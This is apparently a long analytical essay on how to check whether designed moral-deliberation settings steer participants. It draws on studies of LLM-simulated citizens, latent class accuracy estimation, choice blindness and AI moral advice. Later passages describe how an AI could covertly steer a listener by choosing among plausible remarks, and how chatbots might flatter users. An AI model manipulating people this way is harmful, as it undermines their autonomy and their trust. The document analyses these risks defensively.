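The test works only if simulated participants keep their assigned values until something in the environment gives them a reason to change. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that they often do not. In the study, language models played Korean citizens who discussed policy questions in groups of six for three rounds. On six of seven questions, groups reached similar final positions whether their members had all started on one side, all started on the other, or been evenly split. With five of the six models, the final positions were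 also nearly the same whether or not participants could see each other's contributions.

A tester who saw this pattern at a simulated site might conclude that the design had overridden the participants' values, when the language model had done so. The tester could just as easily make the opposite mistake, because far fewer participants changed sides when Jang and colleagues added one line restating each participant's starting position. Adding or removing a sentence could therefore change whether verdicts seem to follow the assigned values.

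Jang and colleagues also recreated the 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, using the survey records of 498 real respondents. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57 per cent at the start and 59 per cent at the end. Simulated support started between 29 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, and ended between 31 and 49 per cent, so all six models ended with a majority against resuming construction, the side that lost in the real poll. The simulation replaced three days of meetings with short summaries and three rounds of discussion, which could explain some of the difference at the end, but not why five of the six models differed significantly from the real panel before any reading or discussion.

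Simulated groups can also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave simulated participants the initial answers of real people who had worked on a logic puzzle in groups. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51 per cent reached full agreement. The simulated versions did so 85 per cent of the time in the model's chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode. On a reworded puzzle, 74 per cent of all simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement among simulated participants is therefore weak evidence that an environment is sound.

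Models also differ in how they respond to a briefing. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared five models with 526 voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative event. The voters became 0.21 points less hostile to the opposing party on an 11-point scale. Simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile with GPT-5.1 and over a point less hostile with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, and they hardly changed with DeepSeek V3. The comparison is a little unfair because the simulated voters had only read the briefing, while the real ones had also met and talked.

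Sending the same simulated participants through a slanted site and a clean one cancels a language model's tendencies only if they are equally strong at both. GPT-5.1 and Gemini shifted in opposite directions when Wali and Tayyab gave them a political briefing, but by the same amount in the same direction when articles about pasta, gardening and chess replaced it. In the earlier model of a verdict, this is an interaction between participant and environment. A tester who used only one language model could mistake it for a slant in the briefing.

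Even a participant with no assigned values can affect the result. Each of Hong and Yoon's discussions included one, and its proposed conclusion won 46 per cent of the votes on a conclusion, compared with the expected figure of about 29 per cent if every participant had been equally likely to win. Discussions also kept returning to the philosophical issues that the novel stated outright, although participants could choose their own questions. People might do the same, so a human comparison is needed to tell how much of this came from the text and how much from the models.

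Using several different models helps somewhat, although language models share many of their errors. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas found that discussion improved the accuracy of mixed groups of three models, but not of groups of copies of one model. A site with 200 copies of the same model could therefore make discussion look useless even if it would have helped real people.

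A simulation may match human behaviour through a different mechanism. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of models accept harming someone for a greater good more readily than single models do. Human groups show a similar shift, but apparently for different reasons, so a design change that prevented the shift in models might not prevent it in people.

Simulated participants are most useful for finding problems that can then be confirmed in tests with people. If a reversed reading list changes the simulated verdict in several models, organisers have a reason to spend money on testing that list with people. They should also run each simulation with an irrelevant briefing and with participants who cannot see each other, to measure how much the models' verdicts change on their own. Finding that a slant has no effect in a simulation is much weaker evidence, because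 the models may not respond to something that would sway a person.

Simulation could also make it affordable to plant many slants. If the checkers caught 59 out of 59, the highest plausible miss rate would be 5 per cent, and 59 simulated sites would cost far less than one real one. That rate would apply only to simulated sites, so the organisers would still have to plant a smaller number of slants among people and see whether the checkers did as well.

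## What can replace an answer key on real moral questions?

Organisers can score checks that use planted slants or factual questions because somebody knows the right answers. Nobody knows the answer to the moral question that participants have come to settle, so judging the environment becomes circular. A good environment is one that leads to sound verdicts, but without an answer key, the only sign of a sound verdict seems to be that it came from a good environment. If participants at one site recommend giving up 8 per cent of income and those at another recommend 2 per cent, supporters of either figure can say that the other site was badly run.

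### The experimenter's regress

Physicists have faced the same circularity, which the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress (*Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, 2018). Experiments depend on skills that researchers cannot fully write down, so the only reliable test of whether someone has done an experiment properly is whether it gives the right result. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, they can't use this test, and they can argue indefinitely about whose experiments were done properly.

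Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars, and six other experiments then found nothing. Nobody had observed the waves before, so nobody could test the detectors on a known source to find out whether Weber's had produced false signals or his critics' had missed real ones.

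In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins describes the negative results as inherently ambiguous, since a physicist who saw nothing could blame either the absence of waves or his own lack of skill. The dispute ended around 1975, after a scientist named Garwin published the first unambiguous rejection and others followed. On this account, defeating Weber took both the negative results and hard work by certain scientists to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

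The philosopher of science Allan Franklin thinks the physicists had better reasons than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he wrote with Slobodan Perovic, explains that the critics had calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy and checking that they could find them. Weber could not find such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and analysis programs, and when they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method, they still found no signals. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false signals, and he had reported simultaneous signals in two detectors although the recordings were made four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement, even though they had no formal rule for how many mistakes discredit an experiment.

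Collins replies that an injected pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argues that Weber could have defended his claims for longer by denying that the two were alike. Collins holds that calibration persuades only people who accept the pulse as a stand-in, but he does not accuse the critics of irrationality.

In the *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin grants that the gravitational-wave case is unusual, because in most experiments the stand-in is clearly adequate. He also discusses another of Collins's examples, a researcher called Harrison who struggled to build copies of a type of laser. People could easily tell when Harrison had succeeded, because everyone agreed that a working laser could do things like vaporise concrete.

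Collins also describes two occasions when organisers secretly inserted fake signals into newer detectors to give the scientists practice. These exercises closely resemble planted slants. Even with a fake signal, the scientists relied on assumptions and procedures they could not prove, and had to agree on what the data meant. Researchers detected gravitational waves in September 2015, and mainstream physicists accepted the result. Physicists can now judge a detector partly by whether it finds the waves.

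### What carries over to moral questions

Much of Franklin's reply still holds, because many checks for malfunction do not require an answer key. Two teams can exchange transcripts and analysis programs, as Weber's critics did, and see whether they can reproduce each other's results. They can also guard against a mistake like Weber's four-hour error by deliberately mismatching their data, for example comparing one site's verdicts about future generations with another's verdicts about unrelated questions. If the analysis still shows convergence, it is faulty.

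Organisers can also rule out explanations one at a time. For example, they can replace the AI assistants at one site to see whether the verdict changes. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued for their result this way, ruling out lightning, dust and faults in data transmission.

Another strategy is to intervene and look for the expected effect. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists trust a microscope more when they inject fluid into a cell and see the cell change as predicted. At a protected site, organisers could give some groups an extra fact that ought to matter. For example, they could say that people in 2300 will probably be far richer than people today, which many ideas of fairness take to mean that the present generation owes them less. If this fact made no difference to anyone who had not already assumed it, organisers would have reason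 to doubt that participants were responding to reasons.

Calibration carries over less well to moral questions. A factual question or a planted slant only stands in for the real moral question, and critics can deny that the substitute is similar enough, as Weber could have done. They would have some evidence, since groups seem to discuss moral and factual questions differently. Protected reflection is therefore closer to Franklin's unusual case than to ordinary physics.

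The nearest moral equivalent of vaporising concrete would be a question on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. If participants left a site approving of torture, nearly everybody would conclude that the site was broken. But this kind of test can catch only gross failures, and it depends on present opinion being right. Organisers in a slave-owning society might have treated the legitimacy of slavery as settled and rejected a site because its participants condemned slavery.

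### A trusted process as the standard

For contested questions, organisers could compare the setting with a process that people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this for the influence of chatbots, using four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 as the standard. If talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in roughly the way a deliberative poll does, the paper treats this as some reassurance about the chatbot's influence. If the changes go in opposite directions, somebody should investigate.

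*DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned each of 4,088 people in the United States one of twelve topics and one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The topics covered 65 proposals from the polls, such as introducing a wealth tax, expanding offshore wind power or making chatbots as human-like as possible. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to the chatbot. Three-quarters of them discussed their topic with it, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. The supplement shows that the chatbots' only instruction in the main condition was not to reveal their name or maker.

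The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both political proposals (p = 0.02) and proposals about AI (p = 0.01). In the group that talked about travel, they found no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). This suggests that discussing the topic mattered, and that people were not just reacting to a chatbot or thinking again about the questions. But the travel group was only a third the size of the other group, so its average changes were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

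Opinions also spread out after the conversations, whereas they had narrowed in the polls. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the AI proposals, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, but could not confirm this. The evidence for the extra spread is also uncertain, since the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

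If flattery was the cause, it would be a serious problem at a protected site. An assistant that encouraged supporters of sacrifice to want more of it and opponents to want less could entrench people's existing views and still produce the same average as a deliberative poll. Organisers who compared only averages would miss the entrenchment.

The case for using a process as the standard is that people who disagree about wealth taxes can still agree on a fair way to discuss them. Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberative polls have three advantages here. The polls do not clearly favour one political side, participants learn relevant facts, and people who change their minds do so mainly because of reasons they accept. In an essay about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the researchers acknowledge that they are assuming the last point. They also warn developers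 against training chatbots to match the polls as closely as possible, because a chatbot could move people in the "right" direction with bad arguments and might sometimes inform people better than a poll.

A deliberative poll is itself a designed environment. Someone chose its proposals, briefing and experts, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make these choices from a "view from nowhere". Suppose the briefing on energy had left out the best argument against offshore wind. Participants would probably have become more favourable to offshore wind, and a chatbot that left out the same argument would have moved its users the same way and scored well on the benchmark. Both could easily omit the same argument, since the people who write briefings and the companies that train chatbots probably rely on many of the same sources. The benchmark can therefore expose only those chatbot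 biases that the polls don't share.

The researchers found few differences between the six models, which they consider encouraging. But this similarity gives organisers less reason to expect that different models can serve as independent checks on each other.

A second set of polls would make the benchmark more informative. The researchers have to assume that another random sample of the public would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. Organisers could test this by having a separate team write a new briefing and run new polls on the same proposals. If the two sets of polls had a correlation of only 0.5, a chatbot whose correlation with the first set was also 0.5 would be doing as well as a second team of human organisers. A correlation of 0.9 between the polls would set a much higher standard for the chatbot.

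Organisers of a protected environment could hold a deliberative poll on the same question before the environment opens. If the poll and the environment reach very different conclusions, the organisers should look for a cause, but they should not require the two to match. Six months of reflection are supposed to add something to a weekend's deliberation, and there would be little reason to run the longer process if it always gave the same answer.

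### Estimating accuracy without answers

Doctors often have to assess a diagnostic test when no perfect test exists. Treating one imperfect test as correct biases the estimated error rates of the others. The same problem arises from assuming that a senior clinician is always right, which Walter and Irwig remark is tempting. Statisticians have therefore developed methods that estimate the accuracy of all the tests at once, using only the pattern of agreement between them.

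Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate two tests' error rates without knowing who is ill, by using both tests in two populations where the disease is not equally common. There are six unknowns: each test's false-alarm rate and miss rate, and the share of people who are ill in each population. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination must add up to 100 per cent, so each population provides three independent numbers, and two populations provide the six needed.

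Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. These estimates are close to the results in the study that supplied the sanatorium data, where the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. That comparison is no help in checking the estimated rate of false alarms, because all 362 patients had tuberculosis.

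The method assumes that each test makes errors at the same rate in both populations and that the two tests' errors are independent. For protected environments, two sites could serve as the tests, and the populations could be people with strong concern for the future and people with weak concern for it. The first assumption would fail if a site misled religious participants more than secular ones and one population was more religious than the other. The second would fail if the sites' teams shared a mistake.

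*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for use when several observers sort the same cases into two or more categories. It can start with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view, and estimate how often each observer departs from them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, applies the same idea to people who label tweets as positive or negative.

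#### An example with three sites

Suppose sites built by Teams A, B and C each give a verdict on the same long list of yes-or-no moral questions, with yes coded as +1 and no as −1. Assume each question has a hidden target verdict, the same for all three sites, and that half of these targets are yes. Assume also that each site is as likely to mistake a yes for a no as a no for a yes, and that the sites' errors are independent.

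The product of two sites' verdicts on a question is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. If these products average 0.48 for A and B, 0.40 for A and C, and 0.30 for B and C, the pairs agree on 74, 70 and 65 per cent of the questions, respectively.

If Team A's site matches the hidden verdict with probability p, then the product of its verdict and the hidden verdict averages

a = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

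Define b and c in the same way for the other two sites. The hidden verdict multiplied by itself is always 1, so it cancels out when two sites' verdicts are multiplied together. Because their errors are independent, the average product for each pair is

- a × b = 0.48
- a × c = 0.40
- b × c = 0.30

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

a² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

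So a is 0.8, b is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and c is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Since p = (1 + a) / 2, and likewise for b and c, the three sites match the hidden verdict 90, 80 and 75 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing the verdict on any question.

There is a second solution, however, in which a, b and c are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. Their products are the same, but the sites are right only 10, 20 and 25 per cent of the time. Hui and Walter's method has the same ambiguity, which they resolve by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That is safe for a tuberculosis test in regular use, but a critic pessimistic enough about human moral reasoning might not grant it for a protected setting.

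The calculation also needs many questions. With 100 of them, the standard error for Team A's 90 per cent would be about 6 percentage points, even if every assumption held. A site that spends six months on one question yields only one product for each pair, which is too few for the calculation. Participants could answer a long list of related questions at the end, but their answers would probably depend on a few underlying views, so 100 related questions would provide less information than 100 independent ones.

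#### What a shared slant does

Now suppose the three sites use the same AI assistant, and its slant decides all three verdicts on half of the questions. The sites always agree on those questions, so the product is 1. The average product for A and B becomes 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.74, and the averages for the other two pairs become 0.70 and 0.65. Repeating the calculation gives estimated accuracies of 95, 91 and 89 per cent.

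All three sites have become worse at reaching the participants' own verdicts, although they seem to have improved. If the assistant's answer matches those verdicts half the time, the true figures have fallen to 70, 65 and about 63 per cent. The table shows what happens as the slant decides more of the questions.

| Questions decided by the slant | Estimated accuracy (A, B, C) | True accuracy (A, B, C) |
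|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 80%, 75% | 90%, 80%, 75% |
| 20% | 92%, 85%, 81% | 82%, 74%, 70% |
| 50% | 95%, 91%, 89% | 70%, 65%, 63% |
| 90% | 99%, 98%, 98% | 54%, 53%, 53% |
| All | 100%, 100%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

A slant that only two sites share can be even more misleading. Suppose Teams B and C make more of their mistakes on the same questions, which raises their average product from 0.30 to 0.60, while everything else stays the same. The calculation now estimates accuracy at 92 per cent for Team B's site and 85 for Team C's, while the estimate for Team A's falls from 90 to 78. The most accurate site appears the least accurate because it does not share the others' mistakes. An organiser who weighted the sites by these estimates would favour the two less accurate ones.

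This happens with real tests too. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) looked at three hearing tests taken by 666 people whose true condition was known. The method estimated from agreement alone that 54 per cent had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42 per cent. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) cites figures from this work showing that the method put the first test's false alarm rate at 12.9 per cent, when the true rate was 40.1 per cent. The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the method counted this agreement as accuracy.

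Pepe and Janes point out that data from only three tests cannot show whether the errors are independent. A fourth test lets researchers model some kinds of dependence, but they usually cannot tell which kind they have. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, ran simulations with five tests and recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. One test in those simulations was independent of the other four, but a set of protected environments may have no independent member, since every team could share an assumption.

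#### What the estimate refers to

The 90 per cent figure for Team A's site is an estimate of how often its verdicts match a hidden verdict common to all three sites, not how often they are morally correct, and this is so whether or not moral questions have independent answers. The hidden verdict is whatever yes-or-no variable best accounts for the pattern of agreement. It could reflect the participants' values, a moral truth, or the opinions of the company that trained the AI assistant. Spencer explains that, under fairly general conditions, the method in effect chooses this variable to minimise the estimated errors, which is why the estimates tend to make the tests look more accurate than they are.

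Spencer's example of criminal trials is closer to moral judgement than a hearing test is. In a study of American jury trials in the 1950s, judges reported the verdict they would have given. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 of these trials, using burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19 per cent of guilty defendants and convicted about 1 per cent of innocent ones. For judges, the estimated rate of wrongful conviction was zero, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. The judge and jury also heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar could have misled both.

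Even with better data, it would be unclear what these estimates meant. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution did not prove it, the correct verdict is "guilty" as a matter of fact and "not guilty" as a matter of law, and the statistics do not show which of these the hidden verdict represents. Anyone applying the method to a protected setting would likewise need a separate argument that the hidden verdict represents the participants' considered values.

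### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure things like intelligence or anxiety, for which there is no perfect test. They call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Reliability limits validity. In the standard model, each result is the sum of a stable part and random error, and reliability is the stable part's share of the variance. If repeated runs of a site have a correlation of 0.5, its verdicts cannot have a correlation higher than √0.5, or about 0.71, with anything unrelated to the random errors, including the values the site is meant to draw out. Higher reliability raises this limit, but the verdicts may still correlate weakly with those values, since the stable part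 may come from the reading list.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate the effect of the trait being measured from the effect of the method used to measure it. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should agree much less, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity). If the same people score high on anxiety, ambition and generosity in a questionnaire, it may be measuring how readily they agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

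In a trial of protected environments, the traits could be views on two moral questions and the methods could be two sites. Nobody could arrive at a second site with a fresh mind, so the organisers would have to compare groups instead of individuals. They could recruit people from twenty towns and randomly send some from each town to Team A's site and others to Team B's. Participants at both sites would consider what people owe to future generations and what they owe to animals. The organisers would then calculate correlations across the towns. The invented figures below show two possible results.

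| Verdicts compared across towns | Correlation if towns' values matter most | Correlation if sites' methods matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same site, run twice | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same question, different sites | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Different questions, same site | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Different questions, different sites | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first row measures reliability, which Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* places on the diagonal of the table. Reliability is equally high in both cases, but the other rows differ. If the towns' values matter most, a town that is generous to future generations at one site is usually generous to them at the other, and its view on animals is largely unrelated.

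If the sites' methods matter most, each site may be measuring something unrelated to either question. For example, Team A's moderators might praise generosity of every kind, so towns whose people tend to follow a moderator would rank high on both questions. Team B might rely on a long reading list that mainly persuades people who enjoy reading. Each site would then rank the towns in much the same order on both questions, but the order would differ between sites.

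Organisers who use two reasonably distinct questions can notice a problem that repeated runs would hide. But concern for animals and concern for future generations may go together because some people care more about everyone, and a high correlation between the two would then reflect the towns rather than the setting.

Campbell and Fiske's table cannot reveal a slant that shifts every town's verdicts equally, just as the rank correlation that Goyal's team used could not reveal a shift that moved every participant equally. To detect such a slant, the organisers would still have to compare the average verdicts at the two sites.

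## Can participants tell whether they were steered?

Organisers need a second site to compare average verdicts, but they can question participants at any site at almost no cost. Participants know things that a transcript would often miss, such as whether a moderator sighed when somebody disagreed, whether they felt free to object, and which argument changed their minds.

Asking participants on the last afternoon whether they were steered would prove little, because people who have given six months to something usually want to think well of it. Suppose instead that a nurse arrives thinking that people owe future generations 2 per cent of their income and comes to think they owe 6. The organisers tell her who chose the readings and what those people believed, and she hears the best case for a lower figure from somebody who holds it. If she still says 6 per cent after a year at home, paying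 her bills and arguing with her brother, that is better evidence that the view is her own than her answer on the last afternoon would have been.

By then she has had every ordinary opportunity to change her mind, and people normally treat a conviction that survives this as the person's own. Carlsmith objects that a brainwashed person would also be grateful, but this objection is weaker here because brainwashers rarely let their victims hear from critics and then go home for a year. The test does assume that the nurse knows her own mind well enough to notice when something has changed it, and that she, or an AI helping her, can recognise a bad argument.

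### Defending answers they never gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a conjuring trick to test how well people know their own moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated statements of general principle, and the rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

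The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that large-scale surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

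Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Fifty-three per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their first answer at least once, based on the agreed judgements of three raters who did not know the original answers.

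Most of these people seemed to have real opinions. The reversals they accepted moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when their original answer was a 1 or a 9, they left about a third of the reversals uncorrected. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at correcting reversals than anyone else.

Psychologists call this failure choice blindness, and its rate varied in later experiments. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that voters detected no more than 22 per cent of altered answers on campaign issues during a Swedish election. In an Argentine version, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, participants detected 40 per cent, and nobody who began with a preferred presidential candidate switched. *Depolarizing American voters* reports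 that participants corrected 12 per cent of alterations in one experiment and 41 per cent in another. Only the first used a paper trick, and people may find it easier to blame a computer than to believe that a paper form has changed.

The false answers can also have lasting effects. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people answer political questions on a tablet that moved some answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of these reversals. A week later, 41 per cent of their answers to those questions were on the opposite side from their original answers, compared with 12 per cent for questions where the tablet had not changed the answer.

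This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people with weak opinions are more likely both to accept a reversal and to change their answer anyway. The tablet chose at random which answers to reverse, so a fairer comparison uses all the reversed answers, including the ones that participants corrected. By that measure, the trick shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and by about 5 points after a week. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

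Among participants who accepted a reversal, the immediate shift was about 10 points larger for those who had to explain the answer. An exit interview that asks participants to justify their verdict could therefore strengthen the view it is meant to test.

### Noticing without saying so

Participants may notice more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures on a computer. Sometimes the computer showed them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Many said they had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the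 experiment.

In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants identified only 29 per cent of the unmentioned swaps. Some may also have worked out afterwards which pictures the computer had swapped, without having noticed at the time. But participants' pupils also widened during unmentioned swaps, which suggests surprise. Neither experiment involved moral opinions. When Hall and colleagues revealed their own trick, few additional participants said they had suspected anything.

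Under either explanation, a lack of complaints should not reassure organisers. Participants who do not notice an influence cannot report it, and those who notice but feel awkward may not report it to the people who ran the site. Somebody independent should therefore ask them in private, both about specific events and about whether anything seemed odd.

Choice blindness is an imperfect model of steering. The experimenters misled people about their own answers within a few minutes, whereas participants in a protected setting would have months to think and could keep a diary. But the experiments do show that a fluent, sincere defence of a view is weak evidence of where the view came from.

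### When advice seems good enough

Designers are more likely to influence participants through advice than through false records. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines how British adults revise moral judgements after receiving advice from a language model. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale between the selfish option and the altruistic one.

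In the first study, 189 people read the same advice, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable but followed both equally. In the second, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. Half got useless answers, such as a recommendation of interpretive dance and potted plants for someone whose colleagues were not doing their share. These participants rated the chatbot much lower, yet its later moral advice changed their judgements about as much as it changed everyone else's.

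In the third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving them good reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price), or no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not persuade them significantly more. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this.

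Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong. Their comparison between good reasons and no reasons is less precise than this conclusion suggests. The published averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons. A 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two conditions would run from about −1 to 7 points, so good reasons could have doubled the effect. But Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing someone.

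So participants might catch a careless attempt at steering and miss a competent one. Their reports may not help much. Participants in all three versions were equally likely to say that they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended. The absurd advice moved people about as far as the plain recommendation did, but in the opposite direction, so these equal rates do not show that participants misjudged the advice's influence. Without a group that received no advice, nobody can tell how accurate their reports were.

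A participant might also reach a conclusion that suits them for reasons that do not fit their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them three AI advisers across eight dilemmas. For someone who cares more about kindness than achievement and must choose between a friend's party and preparing for work, one adviser recommended the party because it would show care for the friend. Another recommended it because it would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that caring for the friend over the long run means not overextending oneself.

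Participants chose the third kind of adviser 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. When two advisers both recommended the option that participants' values favoured, giving reasons that matched those values made no detectable difference to which adviser they chose. Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would consult, not whether they noticed a mismatch, so some may have noticed and not minded. They also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, and participants might have decided differently.

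Still, participants did not reliably avoid an adviser whose reasons they did not share. In a protected setting, an assistant could use an appeal to status to lead someone who cares about the unborn to support a 5 per cent sacrifice. That person might sincerely endorse the figure and discover the problem only when status and care favoured different answers to a new question. The third adviser's popularity is more encouraging, because it suggests that people will listen to a case against their likely choice if it starts from something they value.

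### Mistakes that nobody can find

Organisers could give each participant an AI to help detect manipulation. Dai and Christiano have debated whether this would work. Dai imagines an attacker whose AI imitates an ordinary conversation about philosophy but chooses every remark to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. The conclusion may rest on a philosophical error that neither the listener nor their AI can detect. Dai thinks this danger will remain until somebody solves metaphilosophy, the problem of which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy.

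Christiano replies that the listener's AI should examine a message's effects instead of guessing the speaker's motives. Suppose Alice's AI uses her actual opinion as evidence of what she would conclude after ideal deliberation. Bob sends her a message designed to raise her estimate of how much people owe the future. If her AI knows everything Bob knows, it can predict that the message will raise her estimate whether or not the higher one is right. It will then treat her new opinion as weaker evidence, so Bob cannot push the AI's estimate of her conclusion in a direction he can predict.

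Christiano acknowledges that nobody has defined ideal deliberation, that an AI that defers to Alice may do more than treat her opinions as evidence, and that Bob may know things about other people that her AI does not. He also says the defence could fail if Bob drafts several remarks that a person might naturally make and sends whichever one would raise Alice's figure most. Each remark would be plausible, but the errors would accumulate over many remarks.

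Suppose natural remarks typically raise or lower Alice's figure by 0.1 percentage points and average out to zero. If Bob always sends whichever of three drafts raises her figure most, each remark will raise it by about 0.085 points on average. After 50 remarks, her figure will have risen by about 4.2 points, while chance alone would typically have moved it by 0.7.

Alice's AI could notice this steady rise, but her figure would rise the same way if the arguments for a larger sacrifice were better, so that honest remarks also raised it by 0.085 points each. Bob can tell the difference because he has seen the drafts he rejected. Christiano thinks the problem arises only if the right answer depends on something that other people know and Alice and her AI do not, or if there are safety reasons for her AI to defer to a process that involves other people. Dai worries that philosophy may be full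 of errors that both sides' AIs would miss.

Christiano's defence is strongest when Alice's AI is as capable and well informed as Bob's. A protected site may not meet that condition, because the designers choose the assistants and have seen the arguments they left out of the briefing. Giving participants an independent AI and access to the omitted arguments would reduce this disadvantage. But participants could still hear every known objection and endorse a conclusion that rests on an error nobody can recognise. Comparing sites might help, because different verdicts from similar people would show that the environment matters even if nobody could find a flaw in either team's arguments.

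### What outsiders' approval measures

Outsiders' approval might seem a more independent check, since they have not spent months with the designers. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports surveys of what Americans think of different ways to settle moral disagreements. In the first survey, about 1,000 online workers rated seven mechanisms, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time. On average, they agreed that most of these would produce good social policy, especially in an imagined future where everyone was well informed and well meaning.

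Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that approval fell when they asked respondents to assume that a mechanism had produced the opposite of their own view. Approval fell further when the disagreement was about abortion, though respondents still leaned towards approving of six of the seven mechanisms. Most respondents expected the mechanisms to move somewhat towards their own opinion, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, with correlations below 0.5.

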